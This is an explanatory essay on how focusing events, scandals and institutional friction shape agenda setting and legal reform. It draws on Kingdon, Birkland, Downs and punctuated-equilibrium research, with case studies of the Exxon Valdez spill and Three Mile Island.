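# Focusing events and scandal-driven legal reform

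## What a focusing event is

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled crude oil along a coast that many Americans pictured as pristine wilderness. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after fourteen years of deadlock over oil-spill legislation.

Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event, meaning a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at about the same time. The term is used in the study of agenda setting, which examines why lawmakers take up some problems and leave others alone. The agenda is the short list of problems getting lawmakers' serious attention at a given time, and many serious problems never get onto it. Oil spills were a familiar hazard long before 1989. In *After Disaster*, a comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents,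 Birkland (1997) credited public outrage over the visible damage in Alaska with breaking the deadlock.

### Three streams and a window

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, he drew on 247 interviews he conducted between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transport. He heard that advocates often started with a solution and then looked for a problem to attach it to, which did not match the orderly procedure in which officials notice a problem, list the options and choose the best. Kingdon therefore described policymaking as three parallel, largely independent streams, each with its own people and pace.

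The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. In Kingdon's usage, a condition becomes a problem once people believe somebody should do something about it. Officials learn of conditions from indicators (statistics that track how bad a problem is, such as the unemployment rate), feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events.

Solutions develop in the policy stream. Specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices repeatedly propose and revise them, sometimes for years, until a few remain that look workable and affordable. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) treats the USA Patriot Act as a textbook case because the American right had wanted many, perhaps most, of its provisions for years. Congress passed the act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the commission that investigated the attacks did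 not report until 2004.

The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains the national mood as elected officials' perception of what the public wants.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and favourable politics can be joined into law. It may open from the problem side, after a disaster or a jump in an indicator, or from the political side, when a new president takes office. It closes once people feel that they have dealt with the matter, or give up on getting action, or lose interest in whatever opened it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress how little time this leaves. Attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand, and most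 windows close unused. President Clinton's attempt at health-care reform had a widely recognised problem and a receptive political climate in 1993, but the specialists had not settled on a proposal, and the reform failed. (Why policy stays still for so long between windows is a question for another theory, punctuated equilibrium.)

Kingdon's policy entrepreneur is a person or group that invests time, reputation and sometimes money in attaching a favoured solution to a problem. Officials, lobbyists and ordinary citizens have all played this role. They spend years "softening up" colleagues with speeches and papers, and when a disaster comes they argue that their proposal, had it been law, would have prevented it or reduced the harm. The term does not imply approval. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, include among their examples George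 W. Bush and Dick Cheney, who used the political climate after September 11 to argue for invading Iraq, and they warn that an entrepreneur's aims may differ from the public good.

### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a costly machine that came to stand for the rising price of American medicine. Personal experience would cover a senator who takes up a disease as an issue because a relative has it.

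Birkland proposes dropping the second and third senses. A symbol or a biography has no definite time and place, and advocates constantly create symbols, whereas a disaster comes from outside, often to the dismay of people who wanted to keep the subject quiet. He still treats symbols as important, but as products of the event. Pictures of oiled wildlife in the Alaskan wilderness made the Exxon Valdez spill more shocking than the same spill would have been in an industrial port.

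The definition in Birkland's 1997 book has five conditions. First, the event is sudden. Specialists may expect an earthquake eventually, but they don't know when it will happen, so nobody can prepare for it as they would for a protest rally. Second, it is relatively rare. People get used to what happens every week, and Birkland suspects that events may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent. Third, it does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. Fourth, the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or on a "community of interest", a group of people who are exposed to the same harm but don't live in the same place, such as airline passengers. Fifth, policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. This condition matters because an industry that knows of a harm a year before its customers do can use that time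 to prepare its own account.

Kingdon had already noticed how much the concentration of harm matters. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but an airliner crash kills many people in one place at once, while road deaths are spread across the country and over time. Events close together also reinforce each other. His transport specialists brought up air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision at San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago a few months later.

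DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, applied the definition to COVID-19 and found a poor fit. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful. But it was not sudden for the United States, which recorded its first case about three weeks after Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019. It was global, so its harm was not limited to a definable area. People also did not all learn of it at the same time. The Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on January 4, two days before the *New York Times* first reported on the virus. Congress nevertheless enacted eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. A problem can evidently dominate the agenda without a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

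Birkland's full term is *potential* focusing event. An observer can check the five conditions within days of an accident, but can tell only later whether it changed the agenda. Birkland looked for that effect in congressional attention over the following two years. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If only events that had changed the agenda counted as focusing events, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition, and testing it would teach us nothing.

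The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows why the caution is necessary. Part of a reactor's fuel melted. The event was alarming, unexpected and in a known place, but its political results were less concrete than those of the Alaskan spill. By all accounts it killed nobody, and it left no visible damage. The nuclear industry was more willing to appear before Congress than the oil companies would be ten years later, because it could argue that its layers of safety equipment had worked. The two sides in the dispute over nuclear power had also taken firm positions well before the accident.

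### Disaster, scandal and indicator

The Exxon Valdez spill was a disaster, an event that caused physical harm and that anyone could see. A scandal is the exposure of conduct widely judged wrong, which causes public outrage whether or not a disaster occurred. In "Partygate", British government staff were found to have held gatherings while the country was under COVID-19 restrictions. The affair caused no physical harm, but it contributed to the fall of Prime Minister Boris Johnson. The exposure in a scandal is sudden, though the conduct may go back years. A scandal also comes with a culprit, whereas after a disaster someone must first establish whether anyone was to blame.

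Writers on crisis management make a related distinction between a crisis that an organisation brings on itself and a disaster that strikes it from outside. Petridou and colleagues think this distinction may be naive. They give the example of a restaurant that serves food contaminated by its supplier. The restaurant still should have had checks in place, and the food safety regulator may share the blame. Disasters become scandals by the same reasoning, once people conclude that those in charge could have foreseen the harm.

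An indicator differs from both because it doesn't occur at a particular moment. If a death rate rises slowly each year, a newspaper has no obvious day to lead with it, and specialists usually see the figures well before the public does. The distinction can be less clear when the numbers change quickly. Cases rose so fast in the 2009 swine influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic that DeLeo and colleagues considered the effect closer to the shock of a sudden disaster than to a slow build-up of statistics.

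### How attention fades

The best-known description of how public concern typically rises and falls predates Kingdon's book. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages.

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people take an interest.
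2. Then comes "alarmed discovery". A dramatic series of events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public aware of the problem and, at the same time, confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. Smog comes partly from cars, and millions of drivers benefit from cars.
4. Interest declines, as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and still others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
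5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though still more on average than before its discovery.

Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. The problems likely to do so harm a minority, which he estimated was usually under 15 per cent of the population. They also arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. In his account, attention fades because most people do not suffer from the problem and many would have to make sacrifices to solve it.

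Downs's cycle allows for lasting institutional change, so Downs and Birkland differ less than DeLeo and colleagues suggest when they set Birkland apart on that ground. Downs observed that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the burst of concern almost always survive it and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created in the "War on Poverty" and was still running programmes in 1972, when poverty had faded as a central public issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, later found that governments reorganise most during the peak of public concern or immediately after it, which suggests that much depends on what they set up in that short time.

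After an event, advocates of change hurry to put forward their proposals while the alarm lasts. According to Birkland, defenders of the status quo need only hold out until the pressure to "do something" eases and the costs become clear. He cites the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, which responds to school shootings by condemning hasty decisions and the "exploitation" of tragedy.

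### From harm to enforcement

The path from an event to an effective protective law has six steps: harm, attention, meaning, mobilisation, law and enforcement. In the Exxon Valdez spill, the harm was oil on beaches, birds and sea mammals. Attention followed at once because broadcasters could send live pictures from Alaska to the rest of the country, and Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier.

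The meaning of the spill was harder to settle, because people could blame lax tanker regulation, a crew that was inattentive that day, or the country's demand for oil. Each of these is a causal story, an account of who or what caused a harm and therefore who should fix it. Each also leads to a different remedy. Birkland once assumed that an event narrows the choice between such stories, but he now doubts this.

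Environmental groups mobilised after the spill, testifying before congressional committees more often than they had before and mentioning particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often and preferred to discuss spills in general. The resulting law substantially changed American policy on preventing and responding to spills. Agencies and courts then had to enforce it over years when, if Downs was right, most of the public had turned its attention to something else.

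## Why policy stands still and then jumps

Congress rewrote Social Security, the American public pension system, in 1939 and did not substantially change it again until 1950. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform during those years, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone. Only two very minor adjustments passed. The 1950 law raised benefits by 77 per cent and covered many more people. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) describes this pattern as common in American government, and its account of the reform mentions no disaster that set it off.

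Political scientists call a large, abrupt policy change after a long period of small ones a punctuation. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in the early 1990s to explain both the long stability and the sudden change, and took the name from evolutionary biology. Their first evidence came from eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse, which they followed over several decades. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book on these cases, Baumgartner and Jones wrote that even very powerful industries sometimes lost their hold on policy within a few years. They said this made it misleading to claim, as many observers did, that American politics stays in balance because each side's mobilisation provokes the other's.

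### Attention, images and venues

The theory starts from a limit on attention. A person can consciously attend to one thing at a time, and a legislature or president to only a few. Governments therefore leave most issues to separate groups of officials, committee members and lobbyists, who work on them at the same time and out of public view. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call this parallel processing in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Bargaining inside these groups produces small adjustments. A large change usually requires Congress or the president to take up the issue directly, and even then opponents often weaken the reform before it passes.

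When a single interest dominates such a group, it has a policy monopoly, in which an institution controls the decisions and a simple, attractive idea justifies that control. According to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), members protect the monopoly by presenting the main problem as solved and the remaining work as dull or technical, so that outsiders lose interest or feel unqualified. They also keep their disagreements private, because a wider audience would dilute their influence. The monopoly dampens pressure for change much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature, a process called negative feedback.

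The attractive idea behind a policy monopoly is an example of a policy image, the mixture of facts and emotional appeals through which people understand a policy. Most policies can have several images. A government that sees tobacco as a health problem restricts it, while one that sees it as a source of jobs and exports helps the growers. Critics of a policy monopoly can therefore draw attention to other facts without disproving the ones its defenders cite.

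Groups that lose in one venue can also take the issue to a friendlier one, a venue being any institution with the authority to decide the issue, such as a congressional committee, a court or a state government. In the 1960s environmental groups kept losing regulatory decisions inside a federal agency, so they appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and the act gave the groups better access to the courts.

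A new image attracts new participants, some of whom control other venues, and their involvement brings the image more publicity. This is positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate it with American crime policy in the late 1960s. Crime was rising, but three measures of attention to it also rose together: press coverage, the share of people who named crime the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not try to identify which of the three measures drove the others, because each reinforced the rest.

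### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". They associated nuclear power with progress, jobs and independence from imported oil, and this image helped a policy monopoly form around the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Once the country had decided to build reactors, press and public attention fell, and the AEC, a few congressional committees and the industry's own experts settled the details.

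Opposition to nuclear power grew from the late 1960s. Local activists, environmentalists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns, and the scientists' involvement made it harder to dismiss the critics as ignorant. The critics used the AEC's public hearings on reactor licences to voice their objections. By the 1970s, negative press articles had begun to outnumber positive ones, and more congressional committees had taken an interest, most of them less friendly than the old ones. Cairney recounts that courts applied the 1969 environmental act to licences the AEC had already granted, and that state and local governments used planning law to delay construction.

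Baumgartner and Jones found that the old regime had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1974 the government broke up the AEC and gave safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of change "subsystem collapse". Their 1991 article, as quoted on the web page *Subsystem collapse*, defines such changes as ones that let interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" intrude on policy in critical ways.

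Other evidence supports their timing. Hultman and Koomey calculate that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and they point to the industry's existing economic difficulties as well as fears about safety. The other 60 per cent came afterwards, although some of those projects would presumably have failed anyway.

Opinion polls fit the account less well. Baumgartner and Jones wrote that by 1975 Americans were firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. But The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945 1985* cites a poll from just before the Three Mile Island accident in which supporters of more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 53 per cent to 29. Opponents became a majority only after the accident. The monopoly apparently lost the support of the press, the courts and much of Congress while most people with an opinion were still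 on its side. The accident spread the negative image to people who had not yet accepted it.

Not everyone interpreted the accident that way. The industry pointed to its safeguards, which did limit the damage to the plant, according to The Wilson Quarterly. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the accident "the beginning of the end of nuclear power in this country". *Three Mile Island*, a history of the crisis and its consequences, ranks it as the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. That judgement can be right even if the coalition that once protected the industry collapsed in 1974, because an accident can still transform how a regulator works.

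### A simple model of friction

Attention explains why an issue moves to a new venue, but the venue still has to act. Rules, bargaining and limited attention make it harder for an institution to change policy in response to a signal, an effect called institutional friction. Jones and colleagues write the response of a frictionless institution as R = βS, where S is the signal from the outside world and β is the benefit of acting on it. Friction adds a cost C, so the response becomes R = βS − C, and the institution does nothing until βS exceeds C.

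A simple model shows what happens when ignored signals accumulate. Suppose changing conditions widen the gap between existing policy and the policy they require by 1 unit a year. Policy changes only when the gap reaches 10 units, and then it closes the gap completely. Policy therefore stays the same for nine years and moves by 10 units in the tenth, although conditions changed no faster that year than in any other.

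An event can add pressure, for instance by revealing that a problem is worse than anyone thought. If an event adds 4 in year 6, the gap rises from 6 to 10 and policy moves by 10, four years early. The same event in year 2 raises the gap only to 6, so policy doesn't move yet, but the next jump comes in year 6 instead of year 10. In year 9, an event adding only 1 would be enough to trigger a jump. Two identical accidents can therefore have very different results, and when one does trigger a jump, most of the change comes from pressure that had already built up.

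An event can also lower the threshold. Opponents may be afraid to obstruct a bill in the week after a disaster, or leaders may clear the legislative calendar. If the threshold drops briefly from 10 to 6 in year 6, policy moves by 6, a smaller reform than the added pressure would have produced. If it drops to 6 in year 2, when the gap is only 2, nothing happens, and the event has no effect after the threshold returns to 10. By contrast, an event that adds pressure brings the next reform closer even if it doesn't trigger one immediately.

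Real thresholds do vary in this way. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues 2009) gives the example of the "war on terror", when American advocates could more easily win attention for any issue they could connect to terrorism. The model is less realistic in assuming that pressure never fades on its own. If people get used to a problem or lose hope of solving it, as in Downs's issue-attention cycle, demand to close the gap may fade even though the gap remains.

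### Measuring the jumps

Nobody can observe friction directly, so researchers look for its effects in the pattern of policy changes. Their usual measure is kurtosis, which is high when a series contains many changes close to the average, a few extreme ones and little in between. For n changes x with mean μ, the formula is:

k = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

Two hypothetical policies each change by a total of 10 over ten years. The first changes by 0 in five years and by 2 in the other five. Its mean is 1 and every year lies exactly 1 away from it, so both averages in the formula equal 1 and k = 1.0. The second changes by 0 in nine years and by 10 in one. Its mean is also 1, but nine years lie 1 below it and one lies 9 above. The average fourth power is (9 + 6,561) / 10 = 657, the average square is (9 + 81) / 10 = 9, and k = 657 / 81, or about 8.1. For a normal distribution, the bell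 curve, k is 3. The model produces the first series with a threshold of 2 and the second with a threshold of 10.

Kurtosis does not measure the absolute size of the jumps, so nine 0s and one 2 also give 8.1. Kurtosis is very sensitive to single values. For example, ninety-nine 0s and one 100 give about 98.

Jones and colleagues predicted that kurtosis would rise with the difficulty of getting a decision. They compared 15 data sets containing more than 300,000 observations, mostly by calculating how much each topic or budget category changed from one year to the next. They ranked stock markets and elections lowest in difficulty, because each investor or voter decides alone. News coverage followed, then congressional hearings, executive orders (which need only the president's signature), statutes and finally budgets. The table lists the kurtosis of twelve series in roughly that order.

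| Series | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Dow Jones stock index | 7.6 |
| Presidential elections | 5.9 |
| Senate elections | 4.5 |
| House elections | 3.7 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| *Congressional Quarterly* stories on lawmaking | 23.5 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 |
| Statutes | 23.8 |
| Total federal spending | 59.6 |
| Budget authority by category | 85.3 |

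Every kurtosis figure exceeds 3, and the broad groups come in the predicted order. But statutes have lower kurtosis than hearings, even though they should be more punctuated because a law needs both houses and the president. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated how far the tails of each distribution stretch, and on that measure statutes are more extreme than hearings or news stories. They also found that governments enter new policy areas in bigger jumps than they leave old ones, perhaps because people who benefit from a programme can slow its decline.

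The 2009 study by Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues extended the test to 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. None followed a normal distribution, and budgets were the most punctuated in all three countries. The researchers found that change was no smoother in Denmark and Belgium than in the United States, even though the American constitution deliberately makes it hard to turn demands into law and a parliamentary majority is supposed to govern more freely.

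Their evidence that friction rises steadily from one stage to the next is weaker than they suggest. They consider L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis less affected by single extreme values, their most accurate single measure. A normal distribution scores about 0.12. Their American scores average 0.26 for inputs such as elections and news, 0.26 for the policy process from bills to statutes, and 0.51 for budgets, so they rise only at the last stage. The Belgian averages rise at each step, from about 0.24 to 0.30 and then 0.64.

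### Rival explanations for the same pattern

Some of the statistical claims are stronger than the data support. A power law is a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and it forms a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues treat such a line as a clear sign of punctuated equilibrium. But other distributions also look nearly straight over a limited range. Jones and colleagues warn that one of them, the stretched exponential, may have led scientists to announce power laws prematurely.

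In their own figures for increases in American budget authority, a power law fits only slightly better than an ordinary exponential curve, with an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For cuts, the exponential fits slightly better. The case for abrupt change holds whichever curve is right, because the budget data contain far more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. But the choice of curve does affect forecasts of how often the very largest changes will occur.

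A more serious objection is that different causes can produce the same distribution. Friction produces many small changes and a few huge ones, but so do cascades, in which people copy each other. Legislators may rush into an issue because other legislators have done so, much as investors do in a bubble. News coverage supports this objection, since editors can switch topics easily and coverage is still clearly punctuated. Both research teams accept that they cannot separate friction from cascades with these methods.

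Pooling different policies can also create the pattern artificially. Suppose half of all budget categories are quiet and half are volatile. Changes in each half follow a bell curve, but the volatile half's curve is five times as wide. Neither half contains any punctuations in the theory's sense, yet the pooled kurtosis is about 5.6. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found no difference when they grouped the budget categories more broadly, but they describe their checks as rudimentary. Mixing could more easily explain a kurtosis modestly above 3 than one of 85.

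Large outside shocks do not explain most of the pattern either. In a study of French government spending since 1820, which Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues summarise, the strong punctuations remained after the researchers excluded wars and foreign occupation. Elections are not a sufficient explanation. Of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities British governments announced in the annual Queen's speech, only six came in a new government's first year.

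Some shocks slow change down. An economic crisis can make policy in other areas more incremental, because it takes up the attention that large reforms there would need. In the threshold model, suppose an issue has reached a gap of 9 when a recession raises the threshold from 10 to 15. Reform is now six years away instead of one, and if the recession lasts that long, the eventual jump will be 15 instead of 10.

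### Friction as a cause of disasters

The political scientist E. J. Fagan argues that the errors that accumulate while policy stands still lead to disasters. The two series in the kurtosis example help explain why. Both policies move by 10 in ten years, so both keep up with conditions in the long run. But the gap left at the end of each year averages 0.5 with a threshold of 2 and 4.5 with a threshold of 10. The country with the higher threshold spends most of the decade with rules that no longer match its risks, so it is more likely to suffer a catastrophe that good rules would have prevented or contained.

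If Fagan is right, disasters are partly a product of the political system that later responds to them. Before the Exxon Valdez spill, the same deadlock in Congress that left the coast poorly protected also held up a large reform. This makes it harder to measure how much disasters change the law. A wide gap between existing law and what is needed makes a disaster more likely and the next reform larger, so the two may occur together even where the disaster contributed little to the reform.

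The argument applies best to harms that policy can control. Legislative delay can leave a city with buildings that collapse in an earthquake, but it doesn't cause the earthquake. Jones and colleagues also point out that a government without friction, reacting to every new signal, might have no continuity and be unable to plan. They see some merit in requiring a large majority before a major policy binds people who oppose it.

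## What makes an event draw attention

An event's effect on a stalled policy depends on more than the number of people it harms. About 51,000 people died on American roads in 1979. The DC-10 crash in Chicago that May, one of the accidents Kingdon's transport specialists had in mind, killed 273, about as many as died on the roads every two days. Photographers could show the plane's wreckage, but the number of road deaths on a given day was rarely unusual enough to report.

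Television coverage of natural disasters abroad gives a rough idea of how much an event's type and location affect the attention it gets. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, matched 5,212 disasters between 1968 and 2002 with the evening news on the main American networks, which covered about one in ten. They estimate that for every person killed by a volcano, a drought had to kill 40,000 to have the same chance of coverage, and that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Eruptions differ from droughts in being sudden, confined to one place and spectacular on film, so the comparison can't show which of these features matters most.

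The networks also gave more weight to deaths than to other suffering. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about ten percentage points, but ten times as many people injured, homeless or otherwise in need raised it by only three. Deaths and other suffering had about equal effects on American relief decisions.

### Identifiable victims

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* that people will send money for one girl's operation but barely react to news that more patients will die because hospitals are underfunded. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, a greater willingness to help a specific person than to help unnamed people with the same need.

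In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), participants received five dollars and could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics apparently weakened the appeal of the girl's story.

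Later work has found little or no effect from identifying the victim. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled the existing experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was larger when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) found signs of publication bias in the same literature, then repeated the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations and found no effect. People may give real money differently, so this result isn't conclusive, but the original finding now looks fragile.

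Maier and colleagues suggest that people are insensitive to the number of victims and do not favour a single named one. None of these experiments measured what legislators do. Even if strangers would donate no more to a named victim than to a crowd, she could still help a reform by speaking to reporters and testifying before committees.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes and the people who testify

In a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland examined which features of an event made Congress pay more attention. He recorded each event's size, such as the number of deaths or the value of the damaged property, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably have affected. He then measured how much the congressional agenda on that subject grew afterwards. He has since acknowledged that he measured the amount of discussion and paid little attention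 to its content.

In his lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) lists five influences on how much attention grows after an event: news coverage, deaths and damage, scope, how far people mobilise to speak about the issue, and their attitude to existing policy. This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which he thinks is because earthquakes involve more politics.

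In congressional testimony on earthquakes, witnesses who mentioned a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, while those who mentioned none talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about relief whether or not they mentioned a particular hurricane. Birkland calls natural disasters a field of "policy without publics", which relies on technical experts to press for better protection. Seismologists and engineers had formed a large professional community and won their national programme in 1977. The community of hurricane experts was much smaller, and a comparable programme for wind damage followed only in 2004.

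The hazards also differ. Earthquakes come without warning, which Birkland thinks makes people dread them more, whereas forecasts give coastal residents time to prepare for hurricanes. Several large earthquakes have struck California, while the effects of large hurricanes have been scattered. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, but protection from hurricanes relies on unpopular restrictions on land use. In his April 2005 lecture, four months before Hurricane Katrina, Birkland judged that only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had influenced state policy as much as the major earthquakes had. With so many differences and so few very large disasters, it is hard to know which difference matters most.

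### The Exxon Valdez

Oil spills do have a public of interested groups, and it was divided long before 1989. Congress had been trying since the mid-1970s to replace a patchwork of federal spill laws with a single law. The main dispute was over whether a federal limit on what polluters paid should override state laws that made them pay more. The oil and shipping industries wanted it to, and the House was willing to accept this, but the Senate was not. The two chambers also disagreed about joining international agreements that capped what shipowners had to pay.

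On March 24, 1989, the Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. In Congress, environmental groups gained by naming the spill, because anyone who had seen the oiled birds was a potential ally. Oil companies preferred to talk about spills in general, which was less likely to anger people outside the field. Birkland sees this as a familiar pattern in political conflict, in which one side gains by drawing in a wider audience and the other by keeping it small.

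More spills followed while Congress was working on the bill. In June 1989 vessels spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in the Houston Ship Channel within about a day. In February 1990 a tanker fouled the shore at Huntington Beach in southern California. Members of Congress who represented places far from Alaska now had oil on their own coasts.

The Oil Pollution Act let states impose stricter liability, which settled the old dispute in the Senate's favour. It required tankers to have double hulls, phased in until 2015, and let the government spend up to $1 billion on a single spill from a fund financed by a tax on oil. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final version, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990, seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Most stories leave the news much sooner than that, so the later spills may deserve more credit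 for the law than they usually get.

### Competition for news space

Birkland found that news coverage is correlated with congressional attention, but this does not show that one causes the other. A severe disaster attracts both reporters and politicians, and politicians sometimes alert reporters to an issue they already plan to act on. To isolate the effect of coverage, Eisensee and Strömberg used two things that changed how much coverage a disaster received but were unrelated to its severity: the Olympic Games and the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three stories each day.

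The outcome studied was whether a disaster's victims received American government relief, which happened in about a fifth of cases. The decision usually began with the American ambassador, who could declare a disaster and release a small sum at once. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people, but American television networks were covering a school shooting near Atlanta, a month after the one at Columbine, and did not report the storm. The ambassador did not declare a disaster. About a year earlier, in a week with less news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people, and he had declared a disaster two days later.

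Across the whole data set, a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories averaged 2.4 minutes longer over the 40 days after a disaster, the chance of news coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

Eisensee and Strömberg estimate from these differences that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from about 20 points to nearly 100. The effect for the average disaster is probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief anyway and many small ones would not get it even with coverage.

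The Olympics might also distract the officials themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by leaving out the four most politically charged Games, and relief still fell during the others. If the Olympics affected relief only by reducing television coverage of disasters, relief should not fall by more than coverage does. Their central estimates are a fall of 6 points in relief and 5 in coverage. This gap is far too small to refute their explanation, but it leaves room for some distraction.

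Passing a protective law requires far more agreement than an ambassador's declaration does, so a single busy news evening should affect it less. But an accident that gets no coverage at first may never lead anyone to propose a law.

### From headlines to hearings

Congress responds to news coverage too, and more strongly when the coverage comes in a burst. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. They found 61 "media storms" on domestic subjects, periods in which coverage of a subject rose by at least 150 per cent in a week, filled at least a fifth of the front page and lasted a week or more.

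Without a storm, a one-percentage-point increase in a subject's share of the front page was followed by a 0.26-point increase in its share of hearings over the next few months. Each month with a storm in the previous three added 0.13 points, so the response was twice as strong after two such months. Walgrave and colleagues see this as evidence that politicians ignore a problem for a while and then rush to catch up with it and with each other. They cite the court battle over removing Terri Schiavo's feeding tube, which directly affected one family, and doubt that Congress would have held any hearings on it without the storm.

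The model also subtracts 2.4 points for each month with a storm. At equal levels of coverage, it therefore predicts more hearings for a subject with a storm than for one without only if the subject averages more than about 18 per cent of the front page over three months. Most subjects never come close to that share. The study supports the idea of a threshold, but it doesn't show that editors can produce hearings at will, because it is observational and found that hearings also had some influence on news.

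Media storms are hard to predict from the event alone. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* summarises later research in which Boydstun and her colleagues compared pairs of similar events in which only one had set off a storm. They concluded that a storm needs "heat" (a dramatic event or discovery), "fuel" (recent news and debates that make it resonate) and "oxygen" (free space in the news and attention from outside it). They derived these ingredients from pairs whose outcomes they already knew, so the scheme is still unproven on new events.

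### Clustering and numbing

Kingdon noticed that air accidents reinforced one another, and the same thing happened with the attacks of 2001. The anthrax attacks began within weeks of September 11, and each made the other more unsettling, although it was unclear whether they were connected. Birkland explains that people can dismiss one event as a fluke, but two may look like a trend. Television coverage fits this idea. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" and found the opposite. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

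Repetition over years may have a different effect. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) used Google searches to compare public interest in 18 hurricanes: six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after it. Interest fell significantly during the pandemic and was still lower afterwards. The article attributes this "numbing" to political polarisation and the flood of information and misinformation in those years, which it argues have made both disasters and the stories people tell about them less able to attract attention.

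Six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes vary greatly in strength and in how many people live in their path. People may also have started following storms on social media instead of searching for them. A comparison of three periods cannot easily separate such changes from the pandemic's effect. Google searches measure public interest, but members of Congress also hear from governors, insurers and the professional groups that kept earthquakes on the agenda between disasters.

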